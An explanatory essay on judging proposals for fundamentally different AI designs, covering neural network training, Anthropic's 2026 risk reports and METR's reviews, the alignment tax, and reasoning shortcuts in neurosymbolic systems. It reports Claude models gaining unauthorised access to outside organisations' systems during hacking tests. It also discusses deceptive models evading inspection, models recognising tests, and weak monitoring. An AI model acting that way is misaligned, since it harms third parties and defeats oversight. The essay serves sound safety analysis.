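# How to Judge Proposals for Fundamentally Different, Safer Kinds of AI

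## What it means to propose a different and safer kind of AI

Developers build nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks on vast amounts of data, then adjusting them with feedback and practice on tasks. Some scientists, engineers and company founders think this method is fundamentally unsafe and want to replace it. They propose systems that reason by written rules, systems that imitate the brain, networks of many cooperating agents, or software that comes with a mathematical proof of its good behaviour. Many of them work outside both AI risk research and the laboratories that build the largest models. Researchers, funders and governments have to decide how seriously to take these proposals, usually long before anyone has built the proposed system at full size.

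### How the current approach makes a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of them or more. To make a language model, developers start with random parameters and a huge stock of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, using a measure of error, the loss:

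$L = -\ln p(\text{the token that came next})$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20. The loss is then 1.61. At a probability of 0.25 it would have been 1.39. A procedure with the name of gradient descent works out, for each parameter $\theta$, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a small step that way:

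$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. Repeated over trillions of tokens, these small corrections produce a network that can write grammatically, recall many facts and do a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help it predict text.

At this stage the network only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have people or other models compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, then train the network to favor the kinds of answers that were picked. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts a task many times, such as fixing a faulty program, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Finally, they connect the model to tools so that it can work as an agent that browses, writes files and runs code.

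Developers often write guidelines for how a model should behave and train the model towards them. But the procedure the model uses to choose its next word comes out of training and isn't written by anyone, which is the main reason the model is hard to inspect. When an ordinary program misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A network's parameters have no labels, a concept is usually spread over many of them, and each one plays a part in many concepts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, have traced some of these mechanisms but are nowhere near a full account of a large model. The textbook chapter *ASI Safety*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, says that deep learning gives developers "minimal control and understanding".

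Steering is hard for a related reason. Training acts on a model's behaviour in training situations, where many different internal tendencies can produce the same good behaviour. One model might avoid breaking into computers because break-ins do harm, while another avoids them only in situations that resemble its training. The two will score the same until they face a new kind of situation.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case,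 from January, which was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents happened during hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they probably overstate the danger in everyday use. Still, Anthropic had described both faults in documents on earlier models and had not managed to train them out, and it learned what the models had done by reading transcripts afterwards.

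### Alignment, paradigms and outsiders

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers and users intend. The worry is mostly about competent misaligned systems, which pursue the wrong goal or pursue the right one by means nobody would have approved. AI safety is broader and also covers deliberate misuse and accidents. A founder who promises an AI that never invents facts is offering something useful, but it may have little to do with alignment. Whether it does depends on the threat model, a stated account of what harm is feared, which system would cause it, and how it would cause it.

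A paradigm here means a shared set of basic components, training or design methods, and standards of success for building AI. Replacing human ratings with another model's ratings is a change within the current paradigm, since the components and the method stay the same. A system belongs to a different paradigm if its designers write its knowledge down as logical rules and judge it by whether its conclusions follow from them. Many proposals fall between the two, such as a large neural network with a rule-checker attached to its output, and it is fair to ask how much of these proposals is new.

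Alignment research has no settled paradigm. Researchers disagree about which dangers are central, and some regard others' whole programmes as hopeless. The field therefore has no agreed list of requirements for judging a new proposal.

People inside the field also want a new paradigm. *ASI Safety* reports a consensus among safety researchers that aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, will probably require one. It argues that such a system might get around any safeguard people could devise, that deep learning alone would leave it opaque, and that there would be little room for error. "Consensus" is probably too strong a word, since the chapter offers no survey and predates several generations of models. The chapter does describe detailed plans from people well known in the field. David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, for example, would have future language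 models write a highly realistic simulation of the world, add safety constraints to it, train an AI inside it, and then use formal methods to check that the AI never violates the constraints. The current approach would therefore still supply a crucial part of this supposedly different system. According to the chapter, none of these plans is close to complete, and they would need international cooperation.

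An outsider proposal comes from people without a record in alignment research or in building frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The term describes their position relative to the field, not the quality of the proposal, and it covers people with very different things to offer.

A neuroscientist may know far more than any AI engineer about how animals learn, but never have trained a large model. An expert in software verification, which means proving that programs meet their requirements, knows from experience how safety claims fail, though mostly in systems whose correct behaviour could be written down in advance. An entrepreneur may have engineers and a working product, but also investors who would like the safety claim to be true. An amateur may have only a document. The same person can also be an expert on one part of a proposal and not on another. The verification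 expert, for example, is well placed to judge whether a proof is valid, but much less so to judge whether the proven property would stop a model that deceives its overseers.

### Four families of proposals

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbols and logical rules. In a car, a network might recognise a red light in the camera image, and a written rule would then require the car to stop. Proponents say this is safer because people can read the rules and correct them when they are wrong.

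Brain-inspired systems copy some feature of how brains are organised or learn, such as neurons that communicate in brief pulses, or separate parts for memory and motivation. The safety claim is that a machine with limits and drives like those of people or animals would be more familiar and less likely to go to extremes than a network trained on most of the internet.

Collective intelligence proposals replace one powerful model with many agents that each have a restricted role and work together through rules, votes, debate or trade. The agents are supposed to check one another, so that a bad one cannot do much harm before others notice or block it.

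Formal verification proposals rely on mathematical proof for safety. They start from a specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do, and allow the system to act only with a proof that it complies. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed one of the most extensive versions. *ASI Safety* describes their plan as extending to the surrounding infrastructure, including chips that can run only proven programs.

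An ambitious proposal may draw on several of these families. For instance, agents in a collective might check each other's work against written rules. In that case, it matters which part is meant to provide the safety.

### The baseline in late 2026

Companies now give their models long tasks on real computers, and the models increasingly help to build their successors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, one of which is that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards this as ordinary business. The list also includes the company's decision to abandon its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary flexibility, but it means that a gap in the safety case for the current approach will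 not automatically halt development.

One of the most detailed public attempts at such a safety case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July, including one it had not released. The part on misalignment is more than sixty pages long. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low, that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone noticing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It also lists ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

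METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

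Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. However, in an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak.

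If risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, it stays low only as long as those limits last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November and drew on much wider access to company data, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Automated AI research is a different threat from misalignment, but the finding suggests that the relevant abilities are growing.

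A rival design has to beat this baseline, which is imperfect. But doubts about Anthropic's evidence are not evidence for another system. A small prototype may have harmed no one only because, like a weak model or a chess program, it cannot do much. A proposal should show greater safety at similar ability, or at least give an honest figure for the alignment tax, the ability or money that the safer design gives up. If sixty pages on heavily tested models do not settle whether they are misaligned, a design that exists mostly on paper is even further from settling that question.

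But they do affect how worthwhile it is to look for alternatives. Mowshowitz thinks that if the problem is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, the company mostly needs to execute better. If the problem is well beyond those methods, he thinks things look "rather grim for everyone". Readers who lean towards the grimmer view have more reason to look for alternatives, though they may not find any.

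### Two ways to go wrong

Someone judging an outsider proposal can make two mistakes. They can dismiss a sound idea, and the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody builds the system that would have revealed it. The loss could be very large if the current approach turns out not to be fixable. They can also take an unsound idea seriously, which uses up the time of people who could have worked on something better, and wastes money if a funder follows their lead. If anyone comes to rely on the system, it may also give them a false sense of security.

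A group that tries to avoid wasting time on unsound proposals tends to reject more sound ones, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in 200 is sound and that a careful reading takes two days. A group that reads everything spends 400 days for each sound idea it finds. If it reads only the most promising tenth, and first impressions pick out half of the sound ideas, that drops to 80 days. But the group discards the other half of the sound ideas and never learns which ones they were.

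## The premises behind the claim that a new design is safer

A company might claim that its new AI is safer than a large neural network because it stores its knowledge and goals as written rules that people can read. That claim depends on at least five premises, and readers can judge it better by identifying the weak ones than by relying on a first impression.

1. The system works as described.
2. Its design produces the stated property, such as readability.
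3. That property lowers the risk in a named threat model.
4. The property survives when the system becomes as general and capable as its rivals.
5. People will use the system in place of its rivals, and developing it does not itself add danger.

### A working system and a readable one

Proposers usually offer a demonstration or a test score as evidence that their system works. This can mislead, because developers choose what to demonstrate and the impressive results may come from a part of the system that isn't new. For example, a rule-based planner may get most of its ability from an ordinary language model inside it. Still, a small team can't build a full-scale system without funding, and a narrow result is good evidence for an equally narrow claim.

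Even a convincing demonstration is mostly evidence about ability. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. If a system behaves well in 99.9% of tests, the failures in the other 0.1% are more informative than the score, because a safety claim has to rule out such failures.

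The case for readability is that people understand what they have built by hand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes three routes to transparency, meaning some understanding of an AI's internal reasoning. Developers could build agents out of opaque parts that communicate in readable text, study the insides of neural networks, or move to a new paradigm that doesn't rely on machine learning. His main example of a new paradigm is a return to writing the software directly, so that engineers would already know how the system works and wouldn't have to reverse-engineer it.

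A system with readable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. Anyone can follow a rulebook of ten lines, but if it grows to ten million, each line may still be clear while nobody can predict what they do together. Readability should therefore be measured, which is possible even for neural networks.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks to predict Python code. They gradually forced most of the weights (connection strengths) to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. These networks still learn by gradient descent, so they depart at most partly from the current approach. The researchers then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the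 network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and a later part of the network copies the second signal to the end of the text. On a task with nested lists, Gao and colleagues found that the network averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close its brackets wrongly. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is much better evidence that researchers understand a network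 than drawing a neat diagram of it.

Explaining each of the three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, though, and in more complex tasks some parts still mixed several concepts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports some progress since then, explaining a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time. The same isn't true of the weights in ordinary networks.

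### Two hard cases

People who propose readable systems tend to assume that somebody will notice a harmful goal and correct it. But readable code can contain any goal. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "orthogonality" for the idea that, in principle, people or training can direct intelligence towards any compact goal. Someone who reads the code may want the harmful goal, as a criminal would when reading their own hacking program. A harmful goal can also look innocent. A hospital manager might approve the rule "reduce complaints about pain" and learn only later that the system does this by discharging the patients who complain most.

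One reply is that readability at least gives developers a second chance. If an inspection finds something wrong before release, they can throw the model away and start again. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) calls this a "mulligan", a term he takes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Hubinger thinks inspection could plausibly catch a model that has learned a rough substitute for the intended goal. He doubts it would catch one that is actively trying to trick the inspectors, and thinks developers would probably have to build the checks into training to keep deception from developing.

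The argument that a design is safer because people can read it is a good one if the threat is an accident at a careful company. It is much weaker if the threat is deception, since a deceptive system might keep its real plans out of the parts that people read. It doesn't work at all if the threat is a malicious owner, who may find a readable system easier to adapt. The argument is therefore incomplete until the proposer says which danger reading the system would prevent, and how.

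The other hard case is a system that is safe only because it is weak. MIRI's essay gives the example of a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but also doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous AI six months later. Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe for that reason could stop it either. Hubinger makes a similar point about doing nothing, which is safe in itself but leaves the world as exposed as before.

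A weak system can still reduce a smaller risk. If the risk is that hospitals give patients the wrong dose of a drug, a program that only checks doses may be an improvement on a chatbot, and it's an advantage that the program can't do anything else. Its developers can fairly claim that it makes dosing safer, but the same evidence doesn't show that they have found a safer way to build general AI.

### Safety at equal capability

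*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensity to use them to undermine human control. A test that counts only the harm done can't separate the two.

Imagine two systems on a test of harmful tasks. System A can complete 80% of the tasks but refuses half of them, so it completes 40%. System B never refuses, but it can complete only 20%. Judged by the number of completed tasks, B looks twice as safe as A. If B's developers raised its ability to A's level and changed nothing else, it would complete 80%.

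AgentHarm, a test that gives AI agents harmful tasks with several steps, scores them by how much of each task they complete. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that tries and fails therefore counts as safe. Of the 18 models the paper compared on three safety tests, a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. The safety score alone doesn't show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed.

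Low capability doesn't explain all the differences in safety scores. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored about 33% on GPQA, but their AgentHarm safety scores were 0.81 and 0.24. Models with similar knowledge can evidently differ a lot in safety. The match is imperfect, though, because GPQA doesn't measure skill with tools. All the models compared are also old now.

A strong model can look safe for the wrong reason too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' results on safety tests with their general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well answers suit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. A developer could raise that score by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress in alignment. So depending on the test, a new design might appear safer because it is weaker or because it is stronger. It has to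 be compared with a rival that can do about the same things. If there isn't one, the comparison has to be between the trends in risk as each design grows more capable.

The current approach deserves the same scrutiny. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in misaligned ways that Anthropic's tests would miss, but judged this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited.

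Proposers often say that their safety property comes from the design and so will persist as the system grows. One reason for doubt, from Yudkowsky, is that many problems may not appear until a system is capable enough to have them. A system that can't work out what its overseers believe can't deceive them, so its clean record is weak evidence about a stronger version. Developers also can't just wait and test the stronger version, because giving a very powerful system every opportunity to misbehave could cause a disaster, while a weak system given the same test would do little harm. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and regards it as the most fundamental one in giving an AI safe motivations.

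This objection applies to every approach, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own safety argument. A proposer can reasonably offer a trend over several sizes. Gao and colleagues found that making a network sparser, with its total size fixed, made it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger networks had a better trade-off, and when the number of nonzero weights stayed fixed, both readability and ability improved with size. The trend is encouraging, but it has been established only for small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes keeping these networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as challenging. The largest ordinary networks have thousands of times as many.

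### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

A safe system that nobody uses does little good. Proposers usually expect customers or regulators to prefer the safer product, but it may also be slower, more expensive or less capable. These drawbacks are called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary, the term goes back at least to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Developers have no reason to build the unsafe version if the tax is zero, but if making a system safe removes all its usefulness, the only choices are an unsafe system or none.

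Weight-sparse networks are one of the few proposed designs whose extra computing needs have been measured. Gao and colleagues report that these networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary networks of comparable ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The researchers see a lot of room for improvement, but they think these networks are unlikely ever to become as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training a readable frontier model this way is infeasible.

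The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's distinction between two responses. One is to get people to accept the tax, for example through an agreement that binds all the leading companies, and the other is to reduce it. Some customers might also pay more voluntarily. Carlsmith has some hope that businesses will want systems they can understand and steer, even apart from any fear of catastrophe.

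The tax for a new paradigm currently looks very high. Carlsmith's main objection to this route is that no alternative comes close to the power of machine learning, which seems likely to remain central if advanced AI arrives soon. He replies that developers wouldn't have to switch immediately. They could use machine learning to build systems at about human level, have those systems search for a better paradigm, and switch before anyone builds a superintelligence. He still considers a new paradigm the most speculative route to transparency, and says it gives very little guidance on what to build now. His reply is also less helpful to an outsider with a particular design than it might seem, because AI systems built by the current approach would do much of the work of finding the replacement, and there is no special reason to expect them to settle on a design that someone is proposing today.

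Developing a new design can add danger even if the finished product is safe. Suppose the company with the readable rules has also found a much cheaper way for machines to learn. Competitors could copy the learning method and leave out the rules. The company could keep the method secret, but then independent researchers would find it harder to check the other premises. An expensive design is less of a worry because few people would want to copy it, but it is also less likely to displace its rivals.

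### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger judges each of his 11 proposals on four criteria, two about alignment and two about competitiveness. They overlap with the premises above.

| Criterion | What it asks | Closest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | If the system really pursued the objective in its training, would people like the result? | The property lowers the risk |
| Inner alignment | Will training produce a system that tries to achieve that objective? | The design produces the property |
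| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford to build the system without losing that lead? | People will use the system |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do? | The system becomes as capable as its rivals, and people use it |

The hospital system that discharges patients in pain follows its rule exactly, so its failure is one of outer alignment. A network that learns to look helpful only while someone is watching fails on inner alignment.

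Hubinger's criteria need some adjustment for new paradigms, because he wrote them for machine learning proposals and expressly excluded fundamentally different ways of building AI. He could largely assume that the basic method produces working systems, but the developers of an untried design have to show this first. If they write the rules by hand, there may also be no training, and inner alignment becomes the question of whether the program does what they meant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) replaces "training competitiveness" with "implementation competitiveness", meaning how hard the proposal is to carry out, which suits such designs better. Hubinger also has no separate criterion for whether a property still holds as a system grows, since he asks all four questions about advanced AI from the start.

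### Multiplying the premises

A reader might try to put the premises together with probabilities. If $P_1$ to $P_5$ stand for the five premises, the chance that all of them are true is

$P(P_1) \times P(P_2 \mid P_1) \times P(P_3 \mid P_1, P_2) \times \dots \times P(P_5 \mid P_1, \dots, P_4)$

The bar means "given", so each number after the first is the probability of a premise given that all the earlier ones are true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the system works, and then gives the other premises 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The result is

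$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.0252$

or about 2.5%. A proposal can thus be more likely than not to work, and to be readable if it works, and still be a long shot as a replacement for the current approach. The figure is very sensitive to the guesses behind it. With every guess 0.1 higher it would be 6.7%, and with every guess 0.1 lower it would be 0.7%. The individual guesses are more useful than the product, because they show where two people disagree.

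Some people distrust this kind of calculation. The forecaster Nate Silver once listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of about 1.6%. *The multiple stage fallacy* recounts that after Trump passed the first four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low initial figure may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was assuming that Trump, having passed four stages, would still have no better than an even chance at each of the other two.

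The same thing can happen with the premises of an AI proposal, because a team that is right about one of them is more likely to be right about the rest. Suppose one team in five is excellent and has a 0.9 chance on each premise, while the others have a 0.4 chance. Averaged over all the teams, each premise then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying five of these gives 3.1%. But the true chance that a randomly chosen team is right about everything is

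$0.2 \times 0.9^5 + 0.8 \times 0.4^5 \approx 0.126$

or 12.6%, about four times as high. A team that has already been right about four premises is probably one of the excellent ones, and its chance on the last premise is about 83%. The multiplication itself is valid, but only with conditional probabilities, and people often fill in the unconditional ones without noticing.

Evidence for one premise can also be evidence against another. In the OpenAI experiments, networks of a given size became less capable as they became more readable. If the same is true of a proposed design, evidence that a small version is readable should make a reader less confident that a readable version will match its rivals. Multiplying the premises' unconditional probabilities would then overstate the chance that both are true.

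The estimate also depends on how many premises the argument is divided into. Someone who, out of caution, never gives a premise more than 80% will get at most 33% for five premises. If they split each premise in two and keep the same limit, they will get at most 11% for the same proposal. A sceptic can push the estimate for almost any proposal towards zero by splitting its premises further.

All these figures also assume that a proposal can succeed in only one way. The readable system might fail to replace large neural networks but still be useful as a checker attached to them, though that would be a smaller achievement. It would have to work and be readable, which had a probability of 0.42 in the example, but it wouldn't have to match its rivals in general ability. Suppose that it then has a 40% chance of lowering some risk as a checker, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance that developers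 adopt it. The chance of success by this route is then 8.4%. Both routes may succeed in some cases, so the chance that at least one works is between 8.4% and 10.9%.

Gao and colleagues are already exploring a route of this kind for their own expensive design. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the internal signals of the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to produce the other mark. These results are preliminary. They suggest training sparse networks to cover only one important behaviour of an ordinary model, such as deception, which would cost far less than explaining the whole model. Carlsmith similarly argues that agents built from parts that communicate in readable text could be extremely useful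 to alignment research if people could trust the agents' work, even if that work were very expensive and only occasionally available.

Enthusiasts can misuse this reasoning, just as sceptics can misuse multiplication. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the error. A proposer might list eight ways a design could be useful and give each a 5% chance. If the eight were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 34%. But if they all depend on the same untested mechanism, they may well succeed or fail together, in which case the chance is still 5%.

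## Neurosymbolic systems: do readable rules make a system safe?

Neurosymbolic systems are the most developed attempt to give AI readable rules, and researchers have found a specific weakness in the claim that such rules make a system safe. The rules usually work as written, but a neural network learns what terms like "pedestrian" and "red light" refer to, and it can learn the wrong meanings without any loss of accuracy.

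### How the standard design works

In the usual design, the network assigns a probability to each concept on a list that people drew up in advance, and a logical layer applies the written rules to those concepts to derive the answer.

Suppose the rule is that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and for one camera image the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the logical layer gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. In general, for an input $x$ and an answer $y$,

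$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \text{the rules give } y} p(c \mid x)$

where each $c$ is one combination of concepts, such as "red light, no pedestrian".

People write the rules, but the network still learns by gradient descent. Developers often know the right answer for each training image (a careful driver stopped here) but have no labels for the concepts, because paying people to mark every light and pedestrian is expensive. Training therefore compares only the final answer with the correct one, and the correction passes back through the rules to the network. Developers hope this will teach the network to recognise pedestrians, because the rule mentions them.

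Designs also differ in what they guarantee, even when their developers can all truthfully say that the rules are built in. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain that some designs apply the rules whenever the system runs, so its answer is always consistent with the rules and its own concepts. Another method, Semantic Loss, uses the rules only during training, to penalize the network for breaking them. After training, the network answers without the rules and may break one in a situation unlike those it was trained on.

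### The case for it

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist who has worked on neurosymbolic AI for more than 25 years, argues in *AI beyond ChatGPT* (2025) that developers can't make language models reliable by correcting their mistakes one at a time, because there are too many and people find them too late. He proposes a cycle in which developers extract a symbolic description from a partly trained network, reason formally about what it has learned, and build the corrected knowledge back into the network before training it further. Safety would come from descriptions of the network's modules that people can verify. People could also use these descriptions to ask what a change would do before making it.

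In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts more weight on checking. He compares a language model to a multiplication table, which is useful for the entries it contains and unreliable beyond them. He argues that such models "literally can't sanity-check their own work", so they should be components of larger systems in which symbolic software checks their output. He thinks much else is needed too, including a way to turn text and video into a usable model of a situation.

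The best argument for the design is that written rules are useful, and it holds however good language models are. A written rule covers combinations of circumstances that never came up in training. If the law changes, an engineer can edit one line without changing the network. After an accident, an investigator can look up which concepts were active and which rule applied. A company could also prove properties of the rules before selling the car. These would be large advantages over a network whose decision procedure nobody wrote, but they all depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

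### Right answers from wrong concepts

A neurosymbolic system takes a reasoning shortcut when it gives right answers while its named concepts mean the wrong things. The smallest example uses exclusive-or, a rule that takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network looks at two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and has learned to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

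| Digits in the image | Correct answer | Digits the network reads | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system scores 100% on answers and 0% on concepts. More training data wouldn't help, since the table already covers every possible case.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained such a system 20 times. All 20 runs learned to give the right answers, and 11 of them learned the swapped digits. That is about what a coin toss would give, as one would expect when nothing in the training favours either reading.

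Shown a 0 and a 1, a system that accurately reflected its uncertainty would give equal probability to "0, 1" and "1, 0". The usual design can't do this, because it gives each digit a separate probability. If both digits are at 0.5, each of the four combinations gets 0.25, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", so the right answer gets a probability of only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the system towards certainty in one reading or the other. Van Krieken and colleagues got the equal split from a network that could give probabilities to whole combinations, but they also had to change the loss to reward it for spreading probability across them.

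The swap is the only shortcut here if the network reads each digit separately. A network that reads both at once can read each of the two pairs with answer 0 as either of those pairs without changing the answer, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The pairs with answer 1 give another 4. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, 15 are wrong. Similarly, three of the four combinations of light and pedestrian lead to stopping under the rule "stop for a red light or a pedestrian". The network can read each of those three as any of the three, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings fit the rule, and only one is correct.

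### When the rule changes

The driving example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). A car learns under the rule that it must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. It learns to apply its "red light" concept to both and never uses its "pedestrian" concept. The car still stops every time it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light was red.

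Then somebody reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance and adds a rule that lets the ambulance pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is on the road. The new rule is sensible and easy to read. But when a person is in front of the ambulance, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

The ambulance example is hypothetical. In the 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts turn up regularly in the field's benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell how often they occur in real applications. They add that shortcuts do no harm if users only need accurate answers that comply with the rules, in conditions like those of training. The operators of a factory that sorts parts by a fixed rule might never notice one. But safety claims are usually about new conditions, and one of the design's main attractions was that people could edit its rules later.

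### Proofs about the wrong thing

Engineers can write a requirement such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road", translate the whole system into logic, and have software prove that the requirement holds. The proof needs a definition of "pedestrian", and in these systems the trained network supplies it. The software then proves

$\text{the pedestrian concept fires on image } x \Rightarrow \text{the car stops}$

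whereas the public wants to know that

$\text{there is a person in image } x \Rightarrow \text{the car stops}$

To get from the first statement to the second, someone has to show that the concept fires whenever there is a person, and a shortcut makes that false. In the ambulance, the concept never fires, so the first statement is true only because its condition is never met, and the proof is valid even though a person gets run over. A proof can therefore guarantee safety only if its concepts detect what they are meant to detect. Proofs about whole systems raise further problems.

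### What causes shortcuts

In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four things that developers choose, and each can be part of a remedy.

Whether a network that gives the right answers has also learned the right concepts depends mostly on the rules. With two yes-or-no concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$, the rule $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$ gives a different answer for each of the four combinations, so a network that always gets the answer right must have the concepts right too. The rule "$C_1$ or $C_2$" gives the same answer for three of the combinations, so a network can confuse those three and still answer correctly. Safety rules tend to be like the second rule, because many different dangers require the same response.

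The training data can allow shortcuts even when the rule is good. Suppose a system learns to add digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the data rules out every wrong reading.

The loss also matters, because a loss based only on answers doesn't require the network to keep different things apart. If the network must also redraw the image from its concepts, it can't merge 2 and 4 into one concept, though it can still swap them. The class of networks also limits how many wrong readings are possible. In the exclusive-or task, reading the digits one at a time cuts the number of shortcuts from 15 to one.

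None of the four depends much on the type of neurosymbolic system. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues shows that, given the same rules, data and freedom for the network, the main designs share the same basic set of shortcuts. A founder's new way of doing the logic therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

The direct remedy is to label the concepts. This works well in simple tasks, but in the worst case people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can get the labelled combinations right and the others wrong. A driving dataset with 21 yes-or-no concepts has $2^{21}$ combinations, or about two million.

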